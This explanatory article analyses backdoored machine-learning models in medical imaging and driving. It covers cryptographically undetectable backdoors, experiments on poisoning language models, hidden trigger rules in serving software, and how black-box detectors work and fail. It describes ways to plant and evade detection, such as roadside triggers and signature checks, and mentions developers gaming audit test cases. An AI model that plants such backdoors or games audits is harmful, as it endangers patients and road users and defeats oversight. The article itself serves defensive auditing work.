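Human review is the main safeguard against a wrong X-ray report, but it is weak or absent on the road. A radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the film again. At 50 km/h, a driver who needs two seconds to notice an error and react will have travelled 28 metres. In a robotaxi there is nobody to react, and Sun and colleagues list driverless services already operating in the United States and China.

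Triggers are also easier to place on roads than in hospitals. In most of the medical experiments, somebody had to alter a film or a record before it reached the model, which requires access to a hospital's systems. On a road, anyone who knows the trigger can put a sticker on a sign or set out two cones, without knowing who will drive past. But the attacker has to do this in public, perhaps in view of the targeted cars' cameras. Some triggers are also dangerous to use. For example, a sign that makes other cars overlook the vehicle carrying it mainly endangers that vehicle's occupants, so an attacker would have to attach it to someone else's vehicle.

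Healthcare and driving differ most in how many people one trigger can reach. A backdoored X-ray service may be in use at forty hospitals, but the attacker still needs the trigger on each film. A remote update can put the same backdoored model into every car that uses the component, and one roadside trigger then works on all of those cars that pass it. If 20,000 vehicles a day go through a junction and one in twenty has the component, one sticker there would reach 1,000 backdoored cars a day.

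## What passing a test proves, and which backdoors no test can find

Suppose a vehicle maker runs a supplier's sign-recognition component on 10,000 randomly chosen pictures of stop signs, and the component reads every one correctly. The maker cannot conclude that the component never misreads a stop sign, but it can put a limit on how often this happens. If the component failed on a share p of such pictures, the chance of n correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)ⁿ. The limit is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

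- (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

With n = 10,000, the maker can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n, or 0.046%.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug-safety specialists use it when a feared side effect did not appear in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes that it also works for subgroups. If 400 of the maker's pictures show signs at night, the limit for those signs is 3/400, or 0.75%. Even with the rule, an absence of failures does not prove safety. When a trial reports no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long.

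A vehicle maker should check that its tests are independent. Video frames of the same 40 signs are closer to 40 tests than to 10,000, even if there are 10,000 frames, and counting them as 40 raises the limit to about 7.5%. The count must also start again after every update, because the rule assumes that the model stays the same. A hospital's X-ray classifier will make some mistakes in any large test, so the hospital can use the rule only for a particular error that never occurred in the test, such as calling a collapsed lung normal. For that error, n is the number of films that show a collapsed lung.

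### Inputs that an attacker chooses

The limit of 0.03% applies only to pictures chosen in the same way as the test pictures. Let q be the share of ordinary pictures that happen to contain a backdoor's trigger, and s the attack success rate. On ordinary pictures, the backdoor causes failures at a rate of

- q × s

If the trigger appears by chance in one picture in a million and s is 99%, this rate is about 0.0001%, or 300 times smaller than the limit. The 10,000 test pictures would have about a 1% chance of including the trigger. The maker would need about three million pictures for a 95% chance of including it at least once.

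An attacker who puts the trigger on a sign makes q irrelevant. The component then misreads that sign 99% of the time, even though its failure rate on ordinary signs is below 0.03%. Testing more ordinary pictures lowers the upper limit on the failure rate for ordinary signs but doesn't change the 99%. Goldwasser and colleagues make the same point with a loan example, in which a bank's random spot checks would miss strange behaviour on rare applications.

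An auditor can also search for a trigger deliberately, which may find one that random sampling would miss. The rule of three does not apply to such a search because the inputs are not a random sample. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient search that only queries the model, if a standard cryptographic assumption is true.

### What "undetectable" means

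Their definition compares an honest training procedure with a dishonest one. The honest procedure produces a clean model h. The dishonest one produces a backdoored model h̃ and a secret key, which a further procedure, called Activate, uses to alter inputs. For a model with two possible answers, written +1 and −1, Activate turns an input x into x′ such that

- the distance between x and x′ is at most γ, and
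- h̃(x′) = −h̃(x)

The number γ limits how much the input may change. With an X-ray classifier, someone who holds the key could make small changes to a film of a diseased lung and switch the answer from "disease" to "clear".

To define undetectability, imagine a referee who tosses a coin and gives an auditor either the clean model or the backdoored one. The auditor runs a program A, which outputs 1 if it judges the model to be backdoored. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient program A, the difference

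- | P(A outputs 1 on the clean model) − P(A outputs 1 on the backdoored model) |

is negligible. A program is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter, which is roughly the length of the key. The difference is negligible if it shrinks faster than one divided by any such power. In practical terms, a scanner that flagged 30% of models with this kind of backdoor would also flag almost exactly 30% of clean ones, so its alarms would be worthless.

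The definition has three variants, which differ in what the auditor may examine.

| Variant | What the auditor may examine | A customer in a similar position |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic-access | Averages only, such as the error rate on ordinary inputs | A hospital that reads the provider's validation report |
| Black-box | Answers to any queries the auditor chooses | A hospital that runs its own tests on the service |
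| White-box | The architecture and all the weights | A vehicle maker whose contract allows inspection |

A backdoor that is undetectable with white-box access is also undetectable with black-box access, because an auditor who has the weights can run any query that a black-box auditor could.

### The theorem, and why signatures defeat a tester

The theorem states that if one-way functions exist, then every training procedure has a dishonest counterpart whose backdoor is black-box undetectable. A one-way function is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes seems to be an example, since a computer can do it instantly but nobody knows a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. No one has proved that one-way functions exist, but the secure digital signatures that software updates and online banking depend on would be impossible without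 them.

The theorem covers models that output a class or a single number. It does not formally cover models that write X-ray reports, though the reasoning seems to apply to them too.

A digital signature is a string of digits attached to a message. Producing a valid one requires a private key, while checking it requires only a public key. For example, a phone can check that an update came from its manufacturer, but a thief who takes the phone apart will not find the private key needed to sign a false update.

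Because of this asymmetry, a model can detect inputs prepared by whoever planted the backdoor without containing what someone would need to prepare one. On all other inputs, the backdoored model gives exactly the same answers as the clean one. The auditor doesn't have the private key and can't produce a prepared input, so the auditor's queries get the same answers from either model. Better statistical tests would not help, because the data would be the same.

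The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an efficient program could tell the two models apart using only queries. It must then have sent a query that the two models would answer differently. Any such query contains a valid signature, so the program has forged one, which is assumed to be infeasible.

An auditor could in principle guess correctly. If each guess had one chance in 2¹²⁸ of being valid, an auditor who sent a billion queries a second for the age of the universe would have about one chance in a trillion of succeeding.

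Cruder triggers are easier to find, partly because an auditor can approach them gradually. A patch that resembles the real trigger may shift the model's confidence slightly, and the auditor can follow that shift towards the trigger. An auditor can't search for a signature this way, because a signature with one wrong digit is as invalid as random digits.

Access to the weights would help somewhat against this backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues state that someone who can read the whole model may notice that it contains a signature check, but could not find an input on which the backdoored model differs from the original. Finding the check would be enough for an auditor deciding whether to accept the model, because an X-ray classifier has no obvious need for one. A customer with only query access could find neither the check nor such an input.

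The theorem also assumes that the auditor has no triggered inputs to study. If a hospital keeps every film it sends and one was triggered, an auditor could resend that film and get the same false answer. Comparing it with an untouched copy might show that a tiny change switched the answer. That would be good evidence that someone had tampered with the film, though a natural adversarial example could look similar. It would not help the hospital recognise the next triggered film, because that film would carry a different signature.

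### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem proves that such backdoors can exist, but it does not show that any deployed model has one. Goldwasser and colleagues write that the risk is "real and likely widespread", but a mathematical proof cannot show that it is likely widespread, and they did not examine any commercial models. Their more cautious conclusion, that anyone using a classifier from an untrusted trainer must assume some risk of a backdoor, does follow from the theorem.

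The attacker also needs control over the finished model. A dishonest trainer, a component developer or an intruder in the provider's release system has that control, but a labelling contractor who can only add films to the training data does not. Goldwasser and colleagues doubt that data poisoning could produce a backdoor undetectable to someone with the weights, because existing methods often find traces of the poisoning.

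Another limit is that a signature works as a trigger only if the model receives its digits correctly. Resizing an image or applying lossy compression could destroy them, and photographing a road sign from a moving car almost certainly would. Goldwasser and colleagues say that a variant of their method could tolerate some noise, but they did not test one on images. The theorem is therefore a more immediate concern for X-ray files and patient records, which an attacker can alter digitally, than for stop signs altered with stickers.

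Cryptography offers a precedent for taking mathematically hidden backdoors seriously. In 1997, Young and Yung described how someone could use cryptographic techniques to plant backdoors in cryptographic algorithms. Years later, such a backdoor came to light in DUAL_EC_DRBG, a random-number generator that NIST had standardised. The case shows that this kind of sabotage can reach a widely trusted product, but it is only weak evidence about machine learning models.

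Testing is still worthwhile, because an attacker may use a cruder backdoor. Suppose a customer thinks there is a 0.8% chance that a model has a crude backdoor and a 0.2% chance that it has an undetectable one. The model passes a test that catches 90% of crude backdoors and never accuses a clean model. The chance that it has a backdoor of either type falls from 1% to

- (0.08% + 0.2%) / (100% − 0.72%) ≈ 0.28%

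A test that caught every crude backdoor would lower the chance that the model has a backdoor to about 0.2%. More queries would not reduce it, because any remaining backdoor would be undetectable. These probabilities are invented, and real detectors also raise false alarms, but the calculation shows that a test's value depends on which attackers the customer fears. The test may well catch a careless saboteur, but it leaves the risk of an undetectable backdoor about the same.

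### When the auditor has the weights

Goldwasser and colleagues also proved that some backdoors are undetectable even to an auditor who has every weight and all the training data. These results are much narrower, covering only two types of network, each with a single hidden layer of random weights that training never changes. The dishonest trainer tampers only with how those weights are generated.

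The proofs rest on stronger assumptions than the black-box theorem does. One proof assumes that certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard to solve. Many cryptographers rely on the same assumption for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The other proof assumes that a faint pattern hidden in a large amount of random data is hard to find.

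Networks that read X-rays or find lanes usually have many layers, and developers train most or all of them. Goldwasser and colleagues call their result a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. Papers published in 2026, including *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, extend white-box results to deeper networks. Bogdanov and colleagues also point out that, in one of the 2022 designs, a person without the key can efficiently find adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, so the backdoor would be impossible to detect but would give its owner no special power.

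Since the tampering affects only the random numbers, a customer could in principle prevent it by supplying those numbers. Several parties could also generate them together, if at least one of them is honest. In either case, the trainer would have to prove that it had used them, which takes considerably more computing than the training alone. This remedy suits a customer who chooses the algorithm and the data and only rents computing power, but not a hospital that buys a finished X-ray model without choosing either.

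Further training is not guaranteed to remove a backdoor either. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that anyone can convert a neural network into one of similar size, with one extra layer, that gives the same answers and does not change under gradient descent, the standard training method. A backdoor in such a network would survive any amount of fine-tuning. But a customer who tried to fine-tune the network would see no improvement and might ask the supplier for an explanation.

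### Trigger rules that a defender can reconstruct

*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026) is more encouraging for defenders. It concerns backdoors that an attacker plants only through the labels of poisoned training examples. The attack on intensive-care records by Joe and colleagues is roughly of this type, since they gave some records a particular pattern of gaps and switched their outcomes.

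Kaneko describes a backdoor by its trigger rule V, where V(x) = 1 if the input x is a trigger and 0 otherwise. A defender who recovers the rule can block every trigger, even though the rule may cover an unlimited number of inputs. Blocking inputs one at a time is much less effective. If the trigger is a style of writing, for example, the attacker can replace a blocked sentence with another in the same style.

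In such an attack, the model learns the rule only from m examples that the attacker has labelled according to it. If the model then responds correctly to new triggers, the training procedure must be able to learn the rule from m examples. A defender who has m examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule too.

The defender's copy is as accurate as the attacker's backdoor. Let ε₁ be the share of triggers to which the backdoored model fails to respond, and ε₀ the share of ordinary inputs to which it responds by mistake. Then the copy's error rate is at most

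- ε₁ × P(trigger) + ε₀ × P(no trigger)

If the backdoor misses 5% of triggers and reacts wrongly to 2% of ordinary inputs, the copy will be wrong on at most 5% of inputs, whatever the mix of triggers and ordinary inputs. If there are equal numbers of each, the limit is 3.5%.

If no efficient method can learn a rule from examples, then no efficient training procedure can plant that rule in a model through labels. An attacker who plants a backdoor through labels is therefore limited to rules that the defender can also learn.

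Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights. The inputs were lists of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. Under the simple rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. The attacker trained a model to respond to triggers, and the defender trained another copy of the same original model to recognise them. Both used the same amount of labelled data, including 10,000 triggers. Guessing would score 50% in the table.

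| Model | Simple rule: attacker | Simple rule: defender | Hard rule: attacker | Hard rule: defender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 91% | 91% | 51% | 48% |
| Llama-3-8B | 89% | 86% | 50% | 51% |
| Mistral-7B | 86% | 85% | 50% | 51% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 94% | 93% | 51% | 50% |

Under the hard rule, the attacker's models still classified 82% to 87% of their own training examples correctly, because they had memorised many of them without learning the rule. Both rules depended on a secret, so secrecy alone did not protect the backdoor from the defender.

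Kaneko also repeated three published attacks whose triggers were a sentence structure, a writing style and a statistical pattern of words. Attackers averaged 86%, 79% and 90% accuracy, and defenders averaged 84%, 80% and 88%. The original researchers had designed these triggers to escape particular detectors, but a defender with enough examples could still learn them.

These results do not contradict the theorem of Goldwasser and colleagues, because the dishonest trainer in that theorem changes the finished model or the random numbers directly instead of using labels, and can plant a rule that no model could have learned from examples. Kaneko's result also does not cover attacks that rely on carefully designed training inputs, such as Parsons and Li's attack on laser-scan detectors, which left every label correct.

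### Why the result does not help a query-only customer

Kaneko's proof has several conditions besides the one about labels. A hospital that can only send queries cannot rely on any of them.

| Condition | What it requires | A hospital with query access only |
|---|---|---|
| White-box access | The weights, the architecture, and any instructions or settings the model uses when it answers | Sees its own inputs and the outputs |
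| Labelled trigger examples | A representative set of inputs, each marked as a trigger or not | Has ordinary films and does not know whether any of them is a trigger |
| A self-contained model | The model applies the trigger rule without help from anything outside it | Cannot tell what else the provider's software does |

Of these, the labelled examples are the hardest to replace. The central step of the proof hardly uses the weights, because the defender trains a new copy instead of analysing the old one. That step does require the examples and the attacker's training method. Kaneko assumes the method is public, but providers usually keep theirs confidential, so the hospital would lack that as well. The defender uses white-box access mainly to rule out a secret hidden in the model's instructions and to help choose a suitable network.

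A defender who has the model's weights can sometimes produce the examples. In another experiment, a text was a trigger only if it contained every phrase in a set of one to ten. Kaneko used an existing search tool to propose likely triggers from the backdoored model, then labelled them by watching how the model responded. For one or two phrases, the defender needed no more data than with perfect labels. For three to eight, the defender needed roughly three times as much. With nine phrases some attempts failed, and with ten most did, even with 10,000 examples. The tool was also given the malicious output to look for, which a real auditor might not know.

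Kaneko distinguishes reconstructing a trigger rule from detecting that a backdoor exists. A defender who has a set of confirmed triggers already knows about the backdoor, so the result is most useful after an incident. For example, if investigators have confirmed that a trigger made a service wrongly report some films as clear, they could try to learn what those films have in common and screen out others like them.

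They might need a lot of X-rays, though. In the experiment with lists of numbers, defenders with 100 triggers recognised new ones with only 51% to 59% accuracy, and those with 1,000 triggers reached 67% to 79%. A more obvious trigger would probably require fewer examples. All of Kaneko's experiments used text, so they do not show how many X-rays would be enough.

### Rules in the software around the model

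Kaneko excludes systems in which the model consults an outside program while it answers, and treats them as a problem of controlling network connections. This exclusion matters little to an auditor who runs a model file on an isolated computer, but much more for a service, where the model is always part of a larger system. Other software receives the film, prepares it, chooses which model to run and may edit the answer before returning it.

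Zhou and colleagues use S for the function that actually answers a customer's requests and M* for the model in the contract. A hidden rule in the surrounding software could make the two differ only when a trigger is present:

- S(x) = M*(x) for every input x without the trigger
- S(x) = R for every input x with the trigger, where R is the answer the attacker has chosen

These equations match the usual definition of a backdoor, except that they describe the whole service. An auditor could examine all of M*'s weights and training data and correctly report that the model has no backdoor, and the hospital would still receive a false "clear" whenever the trigger was on a film.

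Querying has an advantage over inspecting the weights here, because every query passes through the surrounding software as well as the model. This supports Cen and Alur's argument that answers from the live system are the most direct evidence about it. Querying might therefore find a crude rule in the software. But the reasoning about signatures applies to the software as well as to a model. Ordinary programs routinely check signatures, so nobody would need to disguise the check as part of a neural network. The next table compares what each method could find.

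| Where the rule is | Queries | Inspecting the weights | Reviewing the serving software |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the weights, with a crude trigger | Might find it | Might find it | Would miss it |
| In the weights, with a signature as the trigger | Would miss it | Might reveal the check, but no working trigger | Would miss it |
| In the software, with a crude trigger | Might find it | Would miss it | Would probably find it |
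| In the software, with a signature as the trigger | Would miss it | Would miss it | Would probably reveal the check, but no working trigger |

Privacy researchers have similarly found that a proof about one part of a service does not automatically hold for the whole. Zhou and colleagues describe work showing that output filters and other components around a language model can leak private information even when the model alone has a proven privacy guarantee.

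An attacker may also find the software easier to change than the model. Adding a rule there takes no training data and little knowledge of machine learning, so an engineer who only maintains the servers could do it. But software is much easier to review than weights because people can read it. Well-run companies also record who changed each line and require a colleague to approve the change, and a rule that overrides the diagnosis on certain films would be hard to explain to that colleague. The engineer might still be able to remove the rule before an inspection and restore it later, so a review is useful only if the auditor has evidence that the reviewed code is the code that runs.

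The amount of software to review depends on the arrangement. On Microsoft's PIN, a partner's container and Microsoft's serving software both handle the film, so an auditor would need the cooperation of two companies. A vehicle maker can disconnect a closed component from every network during testing so that the component cannot consult an outside program, although a rule in the component's own software would remain. A hospital cannot disconnect a service that it reaches only through a network.

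## Detection methods for auditors who can only send queries

An auditor looking for one of the cruder backdoors has to choose which queries to send. Deciding before use whether a model contains a backdoor, known as model-level detection, usually requires more than queries. *DeBackdoor* (Popovic, Sadeghi and colleagues, 2025) lists more than 20 earlier techniques and finds only two that suit a buyer with one finished model, a few clean samples and no access to the model's internals. The paper's own method, also called DeBackdoor, searches for a trigger that works. *Prompting the Unseen* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier method, BProm, which tests how well a model adapts to an unrelated task. *Lie Detector* (Wang, Liang and colleagues, 2025) compares models from two suppliers but requires access to the internals of both.

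Researchers often report a detector's performance as AUROC, the chance that the detector scores a randomly chosen backdoored model as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5.

| | DeBackdoor | BProm | Lie Detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the auditor must see | A score for every class | A score for every class | Outputs, internal signals and weights of both models |
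| Clean data | About 32 images | 1–10% of a test set, plus an unrelated set of labelled images | About 1,000 images, plus 10% of the clean training data |
| Other models | None | About 20, which the auditor trains | A second supplier's model for the same task |
| Queries | About 320,000 per class | Enough to adapt the model by trial and error | Queries alone are not enough |
| Test images | Digits, everyday objects, road signs | Everyday objects, road signs | Everyday objects and scenes |
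| Detection | 74–100% of backdoored models in the main comparison | Average AUROC of 0.98–1.00 | 90–100% in the main comparison |
| False alarms | 0–4% | Depend on where the auditor sets the threshold | 0–10% |
| Attacker who knew the method | Not tried | Two indirect versions tried | Ruled out by assumption |

### Searching for a trigger that works

Suppose a vehicle maker has a closed sign-recognition component and 32 clean pictures of road signs. To check whether some patch makes the component read any sign as a speed limit, an auditor using DeBackdoor would:

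1. Put a random patch on all 32 pictures and measure how strongly the component leans towards "speed limit".
2. Change the patch slightly, for example by altering a pixel or moving the patch, and measure again.
3. Keep the change if the component now leans further towards "speed limit", and early in the search sometimes keep it even if it doesn't.
4. Repeat about 10,000 times, then start again with a different answer as the target.

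Simulated annealing occasionally accepts a worse patch, which helps the search avoid getting stuck on a mediocre one. It would eventually find the best patch given unlimited steps, but 10,000 steps do not guarantee this, so a failed search does not prove that the component is clean.

The attack success rate would be a poor guide for the search. With 32 pictures it can only move in jumps of about 3%, and a slightly better patch usually changes none of the answers. Popovic and colleagues therefore calculate, for each picture,

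- δ = score for the target class − highest score for any other class

and average 1 / (1 + e^(−λδ)) over the pictures, where λ controls how sharply the result responds to δ. This average rises whenever the component leans a little further towards the target, even if its answer stays the same. If it ends above 95%, the auditor treats the component as backdoored. With the λ that the paper recommends, 0.6, and scores between 0 and 1, the average could never exceed 65%. The researchers report values above 99%, so they presumably used raw scores or a different scale, and anyone repeating the method should check their published code.

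The auditor must also choose which type of trigger to look for. DeBackdoor has templates for patches, faint patterns over the whole image, colour filters and warping. Popovic and colleagues compare it to antivirus software, which recognises known families of attack and may miss a new one.

Tests of the method covered more than 5,000 clean and backdoored models. The next table gives the results for one type of model trained on GTSRB, a public set of German road-sign photographs.

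| Trigger | Backdoor affects every sign: detected, false alarms | Backdoor affects one type of sign: detected, false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Patch | 100%, 0% | 100%, 2% |
| Faint pattern over the picture | 98%, 0% | 76%, 0% |
| Colour filter | 96%, 4% | 74%, 4% |

The patch results are the most relevant to driving because, of these triggers, a patch is the most like a sticker on a stop sign. DeBackdoor also detected every backdoor in a test where the trigger was an ordinary part of the scene. The backdoored models misclassified a ram only when it stood in a green meadow. The best of six rival methods detected 62% of these backdoors.

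Against LIRA, an attack that adds different invisible noise to each picture, DeBackdoor would work less well in practice than its perfect AUROC of 1.00 suggests. The backdoored road-sign models averaged 93% in one version of the attack and 59% in another, both below the 95% threshold, so auditors who each had a single model to test would probably have passed many of them. Popovic and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold for such attacks, but an auditor doesn't know which attack to expect. Clean models' scores also vary by search, averaging 10% on road signs in the search for noise and 47% in the search for warping.

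The opposite problem arises if the search allows large patches. In one dataset of handwritten digits, where each image was 28 by 28 pixels, some planted patches measured 10 by 10 pixels, enough to draw over the digit. Patches of that size fooled clean models too, and the AUROC fell to 0.90. Clean models were especially easy to fool into predicting an 8, since other digits need little alteration to look like one. These are inherent backdoors, like those Tao and colleagues found in normally trained models.

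A successful search also doesn't reveal what the attacker planted. The patches DeBackdoor found for road signs had an average similarity of 0.034 to the planted ones, on a scale where identical textures score 1. Random patches averaged 0.013. DeBackdoor's patches often worked better than the planted ones, apparently because planting one trigger makes a model sensitive to others. The vehicle maker would learn that someone could fool the component, but not which sticker to look for on the road.

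### What the search costs

Each search takes 32 × 10,000 = 320,000 queries. A search took about a minute on the researchers' graphics processor, so a vehicle maker could test all 43 classes in GTSRB on its own bench in under an hour. Backdoors that affect only one type of sign take longer to rule out, because the auditor has to search each pair of true sign and false answer. Searching all 43 × 42 = 1,806 pairs would take about 30 hours. An auditor worried mainly about stop signs could run just the 42 searches that start from them.

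A hospital would have to send the same queries to the provider's servers. At the $2.18 per 1,000 images that Microsoft plans to charge for CxrReportGen Premium, one search would cost about $700. DeBackdoor isn't suited to that product, which writes reports, but the price gives an idea of the expense. The 10,000 rounds must run in sequence because each patch depends on the result of the last, so at one second per round a search would take nearly three hours. The provider would see hundreds of thousands of almost identical films from one customer and might well block them.

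Popovic and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew about DeBackdoor. Many of their backdoored models came from the Trojan Detection Challenge ("trojan" is another word for a backdoor), a 2022 competition whose organisers built the models to resemble clean ones statistically. That made the test harder, but the organisers were not trying to defeat DeBackdoor. An informed attacker could choose a trigger outside the search's templates, or use a digital signature, which the search cannot find through gradual improvement.

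### Teaching the model an unrelated task

BProm checks for a backdoor without looking for the trigger. It relies on a classifier's ability to sometimes do a new task without changes to its weights. The user shrinks each new picture, surrounds it with a border of coloured noise, called a visual prompt, and adjusts the noise until the classifier's existing labels match the new classes. With the right border, a classifier of everyday photographs can recognise handwritten digits.

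Huang and colleagues argue that a backdoor makes a model harder to adapt to a new task. In a backdoored model, pictures of every class must lie close to the attacker's chosen class, since the trigger has to move them into it. This distorts how the model separates its classes, which makes it a poor fit for the new task. When they planted backdoors in models trained on CIFAR-10, the adapted models' accuracy on the new task was 33% with one target class and 23% with three.

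Low accuracy could have causes other than a backdoor, so the auditor needs examples for comparison. The auditor trains about 20 small models on clean data, planting backdoors in half of them, and finds a suitable border for each. A program then uses the models' scores on the new task to learn to distinguish the two groups. The auditor finds a border for the suspect model using queries alone and gives its scores to the same program. Preparing 20 models of a standard type took 4.8 hours on one graphics card.

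Huang and colleagues tested 30 clean and 30 backdoored models for each of several attacks. The average AUROC was 1.00 on CIFAR-10 and 0.98 on road signs, even though the auditor's own examples contained only one kind of backdoor. On a harder image dataset with many more classes, they report averages for two types of model as 0.98 and 0.99 in their table but 0.90 and 0.91 in their text. The individual results in the table support the higher figures.

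BProm's results are less reassuring on CIFAR-10 against an attack that blends a faint pattern into the image, as the next table shows.

| Share of training data poisoned | Attack success rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 99.6% | 0.61 |
| 10% | 99.0% | 0.93 |
| 20% | 99.8% | 1.00 |

The backdoor was about equally dangerous at all three poisoning levels, but BProm did little better than guessing at 5%. Huang and colleagues describe its performance as stable, but these figures do not support that. BProm had a perfect AUROC against simple patches even with 0.2% poisoning, so its sensitivity seems to depend on both the type of trigger and the amount of poisoning, neither of which an auditor knows in advance.

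Huang and colleagues considered low poisoning rates and attacks that leave every label correct as two ways an informed attacker might try to evade BProm. BProm did somewhat worse against the second. Neither attacker trained a model specifically to pass BProm's test, and Huang and colleagues say it is unknown how one would do so. They also acknowledge that BProm struggles with backdoors that send each class to a different wrong answer.

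### Comparing two suppliers

Lie Detector suits customers who hire companies to train a model, rather than those who buy a finished service. The customer gives two suppliers the same data and instructions and receives a model from each. If one supplier planted a backdoor, its model should react to the trigger differently from the other supplier's model.

Like DeBackdoor, Wang and colleagues' method searches for a pattern that pushes a model towards a wrong output, but it also favours patterns that make the two models' internal signals differ. They measure this difference with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which compares how two models group the same inputs and equals 1 when the groupings match. In one deep layer of an image classifier, CKA was 0.87 for clean models and 0.43 for backdoored ones.

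Some of the patterns found this way are ordinary adversarial examples. To distinguish them from backdoors, the customer trains each model a little further on clean data and tries the pattern again. If the pattern's success rate falls by more than 20 percentage points, the model is classified as backdoored. In six tests, this step reduced the false alarm rate from between 10% and 30% to zero.

In the main tests, Lie Detector's "detection success rate" was 97.5% to 100% on image classifiers and 90% to 95% on LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. These rates seem to measure accuracy on clean and backdoored models together, because 97.5% of the 20 backdoored models in each test would be 19.5 models, whereas 97.5% of 40 is 39.

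The second step assumes that further training on clean data weakens planted backdoors, but many survive it. Such training lowered the success rate of Liao and colleagues' lane-detection backdoor by only 10 points. Lie Detector's rule would not classify a trigger as a backdoor if its success rate fell that little. However, the method would test a trigger it had found itself, which might weaken faster than the planted one.

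The comparison also depends on the suppliers being independent. If both started from the same tampered component, their models could share a backdoor and react to it similarly. Wang and colleagues assume that the attacker does not know how the customer will check the models, and say this keeps the method robust against adaptive attackers. But the assumption excludes such attackers, so it is no evidence of how the method would perform against them.

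### What an alarm means

Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 models, one of which has a backdoor. The detector catches 95% of backdoored models and gives a false alarm on 5% of clean ones. On average, the results would be:

| | Alarm | No alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 backdoored model | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| 999 clean models | 49.95 | 949.05 |
| All 1,000 models | 50.9 | 949.1 |

The regulator would get about 51 alarms, of which one would be correct, so a model that set off the alarm would have a 1.9% chance of containing a backdoor. The one-in-a-thousand rate is invented, but false alarms are likely to outnumber correct ones if backdoors are rare. Huang et al. and Wang et al. tested equal numbers of clean and backdoored models, a mix in which 95% of the same detector's alarms would be correct.

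The false-alarm rate matters much more here than the detection rate. Raising detection from 95% to 100% would hardly change the table, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to 0.1% would leave about two alarms, one of them correct. The published tests are too small to show that any of these detectors has a false-alarm rate that low. If a detector gives no false alarms on n clean models, the 95% upper limit on its false-alarm rate is about 3/n, by the rule of three.

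| Clean models in one test, with no false alarm | Upper limit on the false-alarm rate |
|---|---|
| 10 (Lie Detector, image-and-text models) | 26% |
| 20 (Lie Detector, image classifiers) | 14% |
| 30 (BProm) | 10% |
| 125 (DeBackdoor, in some tests) | 2.4% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Even these limits are optimistic for a real audit, because the clean models in each test shared a design and training images, and a hospital's X-ray model would differ from them in both.

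A second detector can help. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 0.9 backdoored models and 2.5 clean ones would set off both detectors, so a double alarm would be right about a quarter of the time. In practice the mistakes would overlap, because an inherent trigger in a clean model could set off both. DeBackdoor's alarms are easier to check because each comes with a pattern that the auditor can try on new pictures. If the pattern fails, the alarm was false. A pattern that works reveals a weakness that deserves attention, whether or not anyone planted it.

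A backdoor is also more likely after an alarm if there was already reason to suspect one. If an intruder had broken into a supplier's training system and the regulator put the chance of a backdoor at 10%, the same alarm would raise it to 68%.

### What the weights add

An auditor with the weights can search for a trigger much faster than one who can only send queries. The query-only auditor might have to alter the pixels of a 224-by-224 film one at a time to learn which way to change each, using some 50,000 queries for a single step of the search. With the weights, one calculation gives the best direction for every pixel at once. Casper and colleagues describe many query-based attacks as inefficient versions of this calculation. They add that some failures, including backdoors, are easier to find by altering a model's internal signals than its inputs.

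Analysing the weights can also reveal a backdoor without any search. According to Reese and colleagues, TrojAI, the US intelligence research programme, settled on two approaches. Trigger inversion reconstructs a trigger from the model's behaviour or internal signals, and weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights. Towards the end, the programme explored detectors that need little data or only a single model, and began to shift its focus from finding backdoors to limiting their effects. Reese and colleagues caution that detectors may not work on other datasets or kinds of backdoor.

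*Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification* (2024) describes a method that detects backdoors by training a linear classifier on the weights of example models, and evaluates it on models from TrojAI and the Trojan Detection Challenge. The method requires no knowledge of the trigger and does not use the model's outputs, so it can work for images, text and other data. However, someone has to supply the example models. The highest-scoring entry in the Trojan Detection Challenge learned from the weights of 1,000 clean and backdoored models that the organisers provided, and a hospital has no such collection for its X-ray service.

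Unnervik and Marcel (2022), in *An anomaly detection approach for backdoored neural networks*, detected backdoored face-recognition networks without needing examples of them. The backdoors let one person pass as another. Unnervik and Marcel trained clean networks, described the usual pattern of their weights statistically, and flagged any network that departed from it. After learning from 18 clean networks, the method perfectly separated 12 other clean networks from 22 backdoored ones.

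However, the conditions favoured the auditor, who had the clean training data and knew the network's design. The researchers also examined a layer they knew the training had changed, and they acknowledge that a real auditor would have to try several layers. Few customers could obtain the training data for a model like CxrReportGen Premium or afford to train 18 clean copies.

### The dispute over access

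Cen and Alur argue that auditors need at least black-box access to a model, partly because the alternatives are weak. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can produce many models that behave differently. Studying any of these gives an auditor clues about the model in use, but only the trained model itself shows what it does. Cen and Alur compare querying a model to crash-testing a car, and reading its weights to inspecting every component. Casper and colleagues consider black-box access insufficient.

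Querying a model shows only how it behaves on the inputs the auditor tries. Casper and colleagues add that a developer who knows the test can adjust the model's answers on the test cases without fixing the underlying fault.

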